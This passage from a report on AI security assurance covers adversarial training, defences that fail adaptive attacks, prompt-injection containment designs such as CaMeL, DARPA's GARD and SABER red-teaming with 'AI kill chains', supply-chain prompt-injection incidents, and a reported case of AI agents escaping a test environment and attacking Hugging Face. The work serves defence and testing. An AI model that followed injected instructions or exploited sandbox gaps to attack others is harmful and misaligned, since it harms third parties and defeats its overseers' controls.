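$$\min_{\Theta} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i + \delta_i),\, z_i\big)$$

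The notation is the same as for ordinary training, except that $\delta_i$ is a change to the image $x_i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The computer first solves the inner maximization problem by keeping the weights fixed and searching for the change to each image that raises the loss most. It then works on the outer minimization problem by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The new weights have new weak points, so it repeats both stages many times. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

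The method does not depend on how an attacker searches. A network that withstands the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ withstands every smaller change too. But the computer may not find the worst change, so the method does not give the kind of guarantee that certified robustness does. The protection also covers only changes measured in the chosen way. If $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel may change, a sticker that changes a few pixels completely is outside the limit.

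Adversarial training also tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model that recognises stop signs can use two kinds of evidence. One is the sign's outline, which gives the right answer for 95% of pictures and is hidden in the rest. The other is a set of 10,000 faint cues, such as slight differences in texture. Each cue averages +0.03 on stop signs and −0.03 on other signs, but varies randomly between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. One cue is almost useless by itself. But if the cues vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer for 99.9% of pictures.

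A network trained in the ordinary way would therefore rely heavily on the faint cues. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 in the wrong direction turns +0.03 into −0.03, and the accuracy of those cues falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. Adversarial training leads the network to rely on the outline, which such small changes do not affect. The network then classifies 95% of pictures correctly, with or without an attack, which is about 5 percentage points less than ordinary training achieves when there is no attack.

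If attackers alter fewer than about 5% of the pictures, the protected reader makes more mistakes overall than the unprotected one. The protected reader may still be the better choice, because an attacker can pick the junction where a mistake does most harm. Draper says that developers always give up "a little bit of accuracy" for robustness, and he wanted testers to be able to measure both the accuracy lost and the robustness gained. The ImageNet results for randomised smoothing showed that the loss is not always small.

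### Why defences passed their authors' tests

Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until someone designed an attack against them. The linear classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. An attacker changed each of an image's 10,000 pixels by 0.02, which lowered the stop-sign score from +1.0 to −1.0. Suppose a developer now rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, hoping to erase these changes.

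To test a defence that uses rounding, the developer runs a standard attack program, which changes each pixel by a millionth and measures how the score moves. The rounding erases almost every change, so the program finds no direction to follow and stops. The developer then reports that the defence works.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the right directions without that step and then apply the full change of 0.02. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about one pixel in five crosses a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The score moves by about

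$$2{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 2.0$$

which is as far as it moved before. The rounding stopped the attack program from finding the weakness but left the weakness in place.

DARPA (2021) observed that researchers often believe a defence works against a range of attacks, then discover that even minor deviations defeat it. The Pentagon attributed this to weak testing and a focus on individual attack methods, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. Attackers also have the advantage of going second, because developers test a defence against attacks they chose themselves and then publish it, and an adaptive attacker can start from the published design. Foerster and colleagues cite 2025 research that found defences for language models similarly fragile.

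GARD's most lasting contribution was to testing. Its Armory test bed lets testers vary the conditions of an attack to see whether a defence still works. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library begun outside GARD, gives developers both attacks and defences. The APRICOT data set helps researchers study printed patches that fool object detectors. Google contributed "test dummies", defences with known faults that researchers can practise finding. The dummies address the underlying problem most directly, because researchers use them to learn how to attack a defence that looks sound.

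DARPA set a rule that worked against this aim: it limited GARD to published attacks and told the research teams not to develop new ones. The evaluators could adapt published attacks to their scenarios. But the attack that breaks a new defence is often new itself, so a defence could pass every test in the programme and still fail against the first attack written for it.

### What outlived GARD

The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. Draper expected IBM to continue work on ART and the contractor Two Six Technologies to continue work on Armory. Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates simulation toolkits from GARD that developers can use to test models before deployment.

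Draper hoped that a community would form around the tools and develop a defence whenever a new attack appeared. ART users would then be able to download it quickly. He described this as a "game of cat and mouse". DARPA had started GARD because it saw an arms race that defenders were losing, and Draper, its manager, ended up planning how they could keep pace. His plan resembles the way companies distribute patches for ordinary software, but a new defence for a model may require retraining, with the side effects described earlier.

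### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Other researchers accept that an attacker can fool the model, so they limit what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

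The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service assistant built this way can send a customer a link to their last order, but text in the order can't influence the assistant. In another design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a simple answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document could still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system handles other documents.

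CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. Suppose that the sales manager tells her assistant to find the delivery address in Tom's latest email and send it to the warehouse. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

1. A planning model sees her request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Tom's email, extracts the address and sends it to the warehouse.
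2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It passes Tom's email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the address.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

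If Tom's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the salary list, the second model may follow it, but that model can only return text, and no step in the program sends salaries. CaMeL therefore separates commands from data outside the model, whereas a database does so internally. The program corresponds to the SQL command with a gap, and the address to the value that fills it.

The attacker can still choose the value. The second model might return a false address, and the goods would go there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant that emails a schedule to the user's boss, where a hidden instruction can change what the message says but not who receives it.

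CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The checker follows every path through the program and rejects it if any path leads to a disconnection without approval. It then returns the faulty path so the planning model can add the missing step. This combines containment with proof, but the checker treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

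As noted earlier, people who approve many requests stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data as CaMeL does may make human checks more efficient. For instance, the assistant could ask the manager for approval only when an outsider's text had determined the recipient or the amount. She might then read the few requests she received.

### How much protection, and at what cost?

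The first test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hidden instructions in the data. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance", according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). A later test found a larger loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the AgentDojo tasks among several cooperating agents and attacked each model 949 times in each set-up. They set no policies on data, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

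| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The first agent treated the attacker's text as data but included it in a message, and the second agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction. No attack succeeded after the researchers gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter to keep the two apart.

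The loss of usefulness was measured mainly on a different benchmark, with 112 professional tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it.

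GPT-5.5, the last single model in the table, is the best evidence there for repair, because it resisted every attack without CaMeL. A low attack success rate can have other causes, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, because adaptive attacks in large tests have succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model evaluated. Even for the attacks in this benchmark, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 in every 1,000 malicious emails. Better training has probably made prompt injection much harder, but CaMeL has the advantage that an engineer can explain why its protection should hold against an attack nobody has tried.

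Containment has bigger drawbacks when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover possible pop-ups, error messages and login pages. The plans that Foerster and colleagues tested had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although it improved some smaller ones. An attacker could not add new actions, but a fake button could steer the agent into a branch that the plan already contained. Policies help little here, because a click at the same point on the screen might close a window or delete a file.

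### Which uses can rely on containment?

The answer depends on whether ordinary software or a person can check the harmful action without relying on the model's judgement. If so, established security engineering provides most of the protection, as CISA maintains. But containment does not remove the main risk when the owner has to trust the model's answer.

| Use | What protection outside the model can ensure | What still depends on the model |
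|---|---|---|
| Customer service from a fixed menu | Only the listed actions happen | Choosing a suitable action |
| Collecting invoices | Files go only to the accounts department | Which files count as invoices |
| Email assistant | Who receives messages, and which emails it opens | Discounts, wording and summaries |
| CV screening | One CV cannot change another's score | Each candidate's own score |
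| Road sign reader | A map can correct some errors | What an unmapped sign means |
| Finding objects in aerial images | A person can check what the model reports | Objects that it fails to report |

Containment suits the first two uses but not the last two. Email and CV screening fall in between. Separating the CVs prevents a candidate from sabotaging rivals, but not from seeking a better score for their own CV, as the candidate in David C's example did.

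Whether an owner can accept an unrepaired model also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Nobody can check from outside whether a film recommendation is good, but as Draper points out, a bad one harms nobody, whereas an attack on a car's brakes could kill. An unrepaired model is therefore acceptable for recommending films, but the owner of a car or a weapon needs either a second source of information or a model that resists attack.

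Recent evidence on such models is discouraging. *ARMOR* (2026) tested defences for models that find objects in aerial images against patches designed to hide those objects. With every earlier defence in the main comparison, the hardest patches reduced the models' confidence to between 0.14 and 0.30, about as low as with no defence. Adversarial training was too unstable to be useful. The patch detector from *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper that cites Armory, performed much like one of the defences that failed. The new method in *ARMOR* performed better, but its developers ran these tests themselves, and earlier defences also did well until outsiders attacked them.

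## What do laboratory attacks and security tests show about systems in use?

A patch that hides a truck in an aerial photograph may not hide it from a real drone. Mud may cover part of the patch, the sun may glare off it, or the drone may arrive from an unexpected side. Researchers who test such attacks usually control the image and often have a copy of the model. According to *SABER*, DARPA's page for a programme that began work in 2026, these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is why DARPA considers the risks largely unknown.

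Laboratory results could overstate or understate how well attacks work on systems in use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, treats them as an upper bound. Most studies don't address how the attacker got the model's weights, and they use single images rather than the changing view from a moving vehicle. But most studies also test one method at a time, and Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, points out in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an enemy might combine methods. For example, an enemy who first breaks into a computer and copies the weights has the access that the laboratory study assumed.

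### SABER's model red team

SABER aims to build an AI red team that attacks real vehicles in realistic conditions, and to produce tools and procedures that other red teams can use. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

The Pentagon already has a six-phase process for testing cybersecurity, which Bastian (2025) lists in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders. In the first three phases, testers work out the security requirements, map the ways an attacker could get in, and look for flaws together with the developers. A red team then attacks the system during development. Before the system enters service, testers search for flaws again with the developers' help, and then a red team attacks it as an enemy would. For AI, the slides show only rough versions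 of the first three phases. According to the slides, the Pentagon also has no guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no testing ground for them.

SABER would fill the gap by applying the same six phases to AI. This supports the ordinary view of AI security, because SABER would use an existing testing process for new attacks.

Contractors develop the attack methods, and one contractor combines them all into a single toolkit. Other research teams provide the vehicles. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' support, and measures the results. Because that team scores its own attacks, the arrangement is weaker than TrojAI's, where NIST tested detectors that others had built. The vehicles' developers at least have no part in the scoring.

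### Combining physical, cyber and electronic attacks

Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testers have to consider the whole pipeline for developing and deploying it. His slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere. Before deployment, these include the scenes where developers collect data, the sensors, the database and the model itself. After deployment, an attacker can alter the data the model acts on, query the model to learn about it, or place a trigger or patch where the model will encounter it.

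DARPA wants the red team to link such steps into what it calls an AI kill chain. For example, network specialists might copy a model's weights from a vehicle's computer. AI specialists would use the weights to design a patch, and printing specialists would produce it on a material that does not glare. Suppose that the network specialists succeed 30% of the time, that half of the printed patches still work outdoors, and that a working patch fools the model 90% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds in

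$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 13.5\%$$

of attempts. A laboratory study that starts with the weights and a clean digital image would report 90%. The attacker can try again or choose another chain, however, so 13.5% is not an upper bound either.

The red team gets no passwords or weights in advance. DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to very little. This should show how much a stolen model helps an attacker. The exercises will also vary how conspicuous the attacks are. Like real attackers, contractors who want to poison training data have no guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on it.

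In SABER, attacks must work through the AI. The red team may change a model's weights or its sensor data to make a vehicle steer wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule avoids repeating ordinary cybersecurity tests. But an enemy will use whichever route is easiest, so a vehicle could do well in SABER and still be easy to hijack. The owner needs someone to consider the results of both kinds of test together.

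SABER also excludes generative AI and does not pay for defences. The red team will tell the vehicles' developers about the weaknesses it finds, but the programme does not include repairing them.

### The two exercises

Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week. The first experiment uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the other three. The dates in the table follow from the planned schedule and the contracts' February 2026 start date.

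| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) | Optical and thermal cameras |
| The red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed on the way to its goal | Lower the share of missions that the drone completes |
| Place | West Coast | East Coast |
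| Dates | June 2026 to February 2027 | March to November 2027 |

One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA did not correct the assumption. A RACER vehicle would be a demanding target. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that the programme's vehicles had driven across rough country without GPS or prepared maps by the end of its final tests.

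DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness by

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and money the attack takes, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $\theta_P$, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. The score should rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above the baseline.

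If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, so that $P$ is 0.6, and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5, the score with equal weights is about 1.88. The red team could reach the final target of 2.63 without slowing the vehicle further, by cutting $T$ and $C$ to about 0.27. That would be progress, because a cheaper, quicker attack is more dangerous. But a commander could not tell from the score alone how much the vehicle will slow down.

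A higher score would also be imperfect evidence that the new tools caused the improvement. By the last experiment, the red team will have spent months learning about the vehicle and might have improved even with the old tools. A second red team that kept the old tools would separate the two effects, but the published plan does not include one.

### Contracts but no public results

SABER started about three months later than planned. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million in a competition with 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to DARPA's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and more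 may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

DARPA planned to run three of the first exercise's four experiments by December 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most important ones, since participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. Secrecy is reasonable when the results describe how to stop American vehicles, but it means that only people with clearance can inspect the evidence for trusting those vehicles.

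SABER's intended users include US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing. If they adopt its procedures, SABER could change which systems enter service, even if outsiders never see the test scores.

### Do real attackers use research methods?

An army might steal a model's weights and print special patches, but criminals seem to prefer simpler methods, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Most evasion research calculates gradients, which measure how a model's answer changes with each part of the input. One of the paper's three case studies looked at phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The criminals had tried to get past a commercial detector with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* concludes that researchers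 should pay more attention to the cost of an attack, which SABER's score takes into account.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections is consistent with this view. The malicious PyTorch package and the malicious model files on Hugging Face attacked ordinary software. Researchers who scanned public models for Trojans found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

In July 2025, somebody got an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a programming assistant. According to Amazon, a mistake in the code stopped the instruction from working. In August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers. These versions prompted AI assistants on the victims' computers to help find files worth stealing.

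In both cases, the attackers got in through an ordinary weakness in the software supply chain, and neither attack required any calculation about a model. But both also relied on an assistant following instructions in a stranger's text, which is a weakness of the model. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. The claim that real attackers avoid the mathematical methods therefore still looks right, but it no longer implies that they do not attack models.

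Incident records are a poor guide to how often attacks happen because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and an evasion attack can look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a sign-reading system makes 1,000 mistakes a year, five of them caused by attackers. Investigators who examine 50 of the mistakes at random will miss all five about 77% of the time, even if they can recognise an attack when they see one. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems are in use. Some public collections, such as MITRE's ATLAS, also mix real incidents with researchers' exercises, so counting every entry as a real incident exaggerates the danger.

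The records are probably better evidence about criminals than about armies. A criminal who can steal passwords with a blurred logo has no reason to develop a mathematical attack on the model. A military enemy may have its own laboratory and a captured drone to study, and has good reason to keep a working attack secret until a war. For most companies, the records support fixing ordinary weaknesses first, as CISA advises, but they are much weaker grounds for a defence ministry to ignore attacks on the model.

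### When agents escaped from a test

The attackers in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An ordinary control failed, since the shared package service described earlier left the agents a way out of the test environment. An engineer who knew nothing about neural networks could have found that route by tracing every connection out of the environment.

The breach resulted from the agents' behaviour as well as a gap in the network restrictions. The agents used the gap and then attacked another company's systems, which most employees who discovered such a gap would not do. If the service had been properly closed, the agents might still have had the same tendency without anyone seeing its consequences.

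The two failures need different evidence to show that they have been fixed. An engineer can close the service and confirm that requests no longer get through. To show that the agents would not use another gap, OpenAI would have to test them in many situations, and they might still behave differently in one that the testers had not thought of. It therefore makes sense to repair the control first, but doing so does not show that the agents have changed.

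A test environment for capable agents is a system in use, so independent testers need to attack its barriers before the agents go in. The breach exposed Hugging Face to a risk from OpenAI's evaluation that it had not agreed to bear. A breach may also make the test score less valid, because an agent that can reach outside systems may get help that the test was meant to exclude.

### What a passed test proves

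Suppose that a vehicle completes 300 random trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{300}$. Testers usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A vehicle with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%, but not that it is zero.

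For an attacker, 1% may be plenty. Someone who succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance over 100 tries below 1%, the success rate would have to be below about 0.01%. Confirming that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is possible for a chatbot but hardly for a drone. If a red team fails to stop a drone in 40 missions, the true success rate of its attack could still be as high as 7%.

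These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is seldom true in the field. If a team runs 30 trials a day for 10 days, and the weather decides whether the model fails, the 300 trials count as only 10. Even if the model passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

A bigger problem, as the linear classifier showed, is that attackers choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a vehicle meets 10,000 equally common kinds of scene and always fails in one of them. Its failure rate is 0.01%, and it has a 97% chance of passing 300 random trials. The testers' 1% limit on the failure rate is correct, but an attacker who finds the scene and can recreate it will succeed every time.

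A red team searches for such scenes, and finding one proves that the weakness exists. How much a failed search shows depends on how good the search was, so the team's report should state how long it worked, what it knew, and which methods it tried. A team that runs only standard attacks may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find, as in tests of defences for image classifiers.

Evaluators can measure how well a red team searches by planting weaknesses in a test version of the system. If the team finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses but none in the real version, that is stronger evidence that the real version has few weaknesses than if it had found only three of the 20. Evaluators can also compare two red teams that work separately. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's 12. Its 10 are therefore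 probably about half of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, as teams with similar training probably would.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a vehicle's model on new terrain changes its weights, so an attack that failed before may now work. Companies that use a language model over the internet may not know when the supplier has changed it. New tools or instructions can also change an agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

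Suppose each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing an exploitable weakness. Over a year, the chance that at least one update does so is about 46%, and an owner who relies on last year's certificate would not know whether this had happened.

Developers can repeat old attacks after every update, with little effort if the attacks are automated. This shows whether an old weakness has returned but not whether a new one has appeared. Small changes in the attack success rate are also hard to detect. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of noticing the difference, which is more than a week of field experiments can provide.

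SABER's exercises include a working pipeline for retraining models, so they cover part of this problem. A red team's result should name the exact version of the model, the software around it and the data it was trained on, so that the owner can decide which changes require a new test. New weights require one, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu probably does not.

### Putting the evidence together

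No single test can justify confidence in a complicated system, so engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write assurance cases. The engineers start with a claim about a stated use of the system, divide it into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence is enough.

A possible claim about a driverless supply truck is that an enemy at the roadside cannot make it leave its route or hit anyone. The case might look like this:

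| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck stops for obstacles even if its main model misses them | Analysis and tests of a separate sensor and the brakes | An attack that fools both systems |
| The model rarely fails by chance on these roads | Random trials, with a limit on the failure rate | New terrain or a different season |
| Patches and lights at the roadside do not divert the truck | Field attacks by a red team with stated skills, time and access | An attack that the red team did not try |
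| Nobody tampered with the model before delivery | Signed records of the data and weights, and a scan for Trojans | Poisoned examples in the approved data |
| Operators notice an attack that gets through | Drills, and logs from trucks in use | An attack that looks like an ordinary mistake |

The claims need different kinds of evidence, and all three views of AI assurance contribute. An engineer might prove the first claim mathematically, while the third needs methods that cybersecurity did not have. Signed records are standard security practice.

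If the red team finds a patch that diverts the truck, the third claim is false. The developers can then improve the model and ask for another attack, or narrow the overall claim, for instance by allowing the truck only on roads that soldiers have inspected. Narrowing the claim makes the truck less useful, but an engineer can check the narrower claim more easily.

Monitoring shows whether the test results still hold once the truck is in use. If testing showed a failure rate of at most 1%, then 300 trips should produce no more than about three failures on average. Nine or more would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. Either the roads differ from those in the trials or somebody is interfering. The operators should stop relying on the old figure until they know which.

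Monitoring can also make a known weakness harder to exploit. Suppose that each attempt on an email assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and that operators notice 5% of failed attempts and then block the attacker. An attacker who could keep trying for ever would be certain to succeed eventually. With monitoring, the chance of succeeding before the operators notice is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

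This is a large improvement from a fairly poor monitor, but it disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the model or return under a new name after every block.

An assurance case can be badly wrong and still look complete. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Years of use without a known attack could encourage the same mistake about AI systems. One protection is to pay an independent reviewer, before the owner accepts a case, to look for ways each claim could be false.

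The hardest part is deciding how much evidence is enough. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident records, but the supply truck's developers have few comparable records of attacks, so two careful reviewers could read the same case and reach different decisions.

### NIST's new platform and the lack of agreed measures

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a testing service called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations give NIST a task and data that nobody else has, and developers submit models to be tested on them. Since the data stay secret, a developer cannot have trained a model on the answers. NIST similarly hid models from TrojAI's teams.

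In the first three tasks, models that process both images and text analyse material from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The service is voluntary and still very small. According to the road map from NIST (2026), it started with results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests and handle sensitive government data. NIST will publish each model's scores with their statistical uncertainty, which many companies leave out when they announce results.

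AITE could provide good evidence for claims like the second one in the truck's assurance case, but its published description covers performance and does not mention attacks. A model could rank first and still fail whenever someone shows it a patch. NIST's *FAQs* also warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks while the collection is small. An army that wants to know how a model performs on desert roads would therefore have to supply images of them.

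Security testers do not agree on what to count. Suppose two companies each test an email assistant with 50 malicious tasks, making 100 attempts at each. The first reports that 1% of attempts succeed, and the second reports that at least one attempt succeeds in 63% of tasks. Their assistants may be equally secure. The figures also depend on what the attackers knew, how much computing power they had, and whether an attack counts as successful if the assistant starts a harmful action but does not finish it.

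SABER has a similar problem. DARPA may change the weights in its score between the two exercises, because time might matter more in an attack on a drone than in one on a ground vehicle. Changing them is sensible for each exercise, but then the scores can't show which of the two is more secure.

NIST's draft *TEVV-Athlon* framework, released in August 2026, moves further from a common measure. It helps each organisation build its own evaluation from a set of tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. A hospital and an air force need different tests, but a buyer comparing two suppliers needs at least some results that both obtained in the same way. It would help if every supplier reported at least the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the version tested. The buyer could work out most of the other figures from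 these, and nobody would have to agree on how secure a system must be.

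## Do existing systems for reporting flaws and setting standards cover AI?

A red team that finds a weakness in a product can tell the developer, but any other organisations running the same model or library also need to know. Ordinary software has had a public system for such warnings since 1999. That system handles the code around AI models fairly well but has trouble with the models themselves, and standards for AI security only partly make up for that.

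### How a software flaw gets a number and a score

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, so that people can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe it as a voluntary, international effort. The nonprofit MITRE maintains it, with CISA among its sponsors. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains what happens to a report:

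1. Whoever found the flaw contacts a numbering authority, which may be the company that makes the software.
2. The authority decides whether the flaw qualifies, and whether it needs one number or several.
3. The authority publishes a record with the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. If the vendor challenges the flaw's validity, the record may carry a "disputed" tag.
4. The record appears, typically within an hour, in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs.
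5. For records it gives priority, NIST then "enriches" the entry. It adds a category of weakness, a severity score if there isn't one, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions.

A company's scanner can compare the software on its computers with a list of known flaws and alert the company to any matches. People who find a flaw normally tell the vendor first and keep it secret until a patch is ready, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

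The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the basic score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \big(1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big)$$

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. $V$ is 0.85 if an attacker can reach the target over a network and 0.2 if they must physically handle it. $X$ is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. $P$ is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, and $U$ is 0.85 if they need no help from a user.

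The flaw in LangChain's calculator, described in the first section, let a stranger run any program over a network. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, which gives an impact of 5.87. The exploitability is 3.89, and the overall score is 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical.

### A flaw that fits and a flaw that doesn't

In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates flaw reports, published a note warning that neural networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, are open to evasion attacks. One of its examples was a 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed road made a Tesla change lanes.

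| Step | LangChain's calculator | Classifiers that chosen inputs can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Every release up to 0.0.131 | Any neural network trained by gradient descent |
| Severity | 9.8 | 0, with every field blank |
| Fix | Replace the code that ran arbitrary commands | No specific practical solution known |
| Who must be told | LangChain's developers, then its users | No vendor in particular, and CERT/CC notified none |

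The zero doesn't mean that the weakness is harmless. CERT/CC left the fields blank because the effect depends on what the model is for.

The process already has trouble identifying the affected version. A scanner can look for LangChain 0.0.131, but an alert covering every neural network would be useless to the scanner's owner. Someone who finds a flaw could instead report it in one particular model. That has worked at least once. The spam filter in Proofpoint Email Protection received the number CVE-2019-20634 because attackers could copy its model and use the copy to get messages past the filter. But if the company retrained the filter, nobody could tell from the number whether the new weights were still vulnerable.

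Scoring a single model with CVSS is also hard. A sign reader that misreads a sign has lost integrity, but no data have leaked and nothing has stopped working. The score is 7.5 if an attacker can send it pictures over a network and the scorer rates the loss as high. It falls to 2.4 if the scorer decides that the attacker has to handle something physically and rates the loss as low. CVSS has optional fields for the setting, which each owner would have to fill in, but it has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest field only separates simple attacks from complex ones. Changing it from simple to complex lowers the 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

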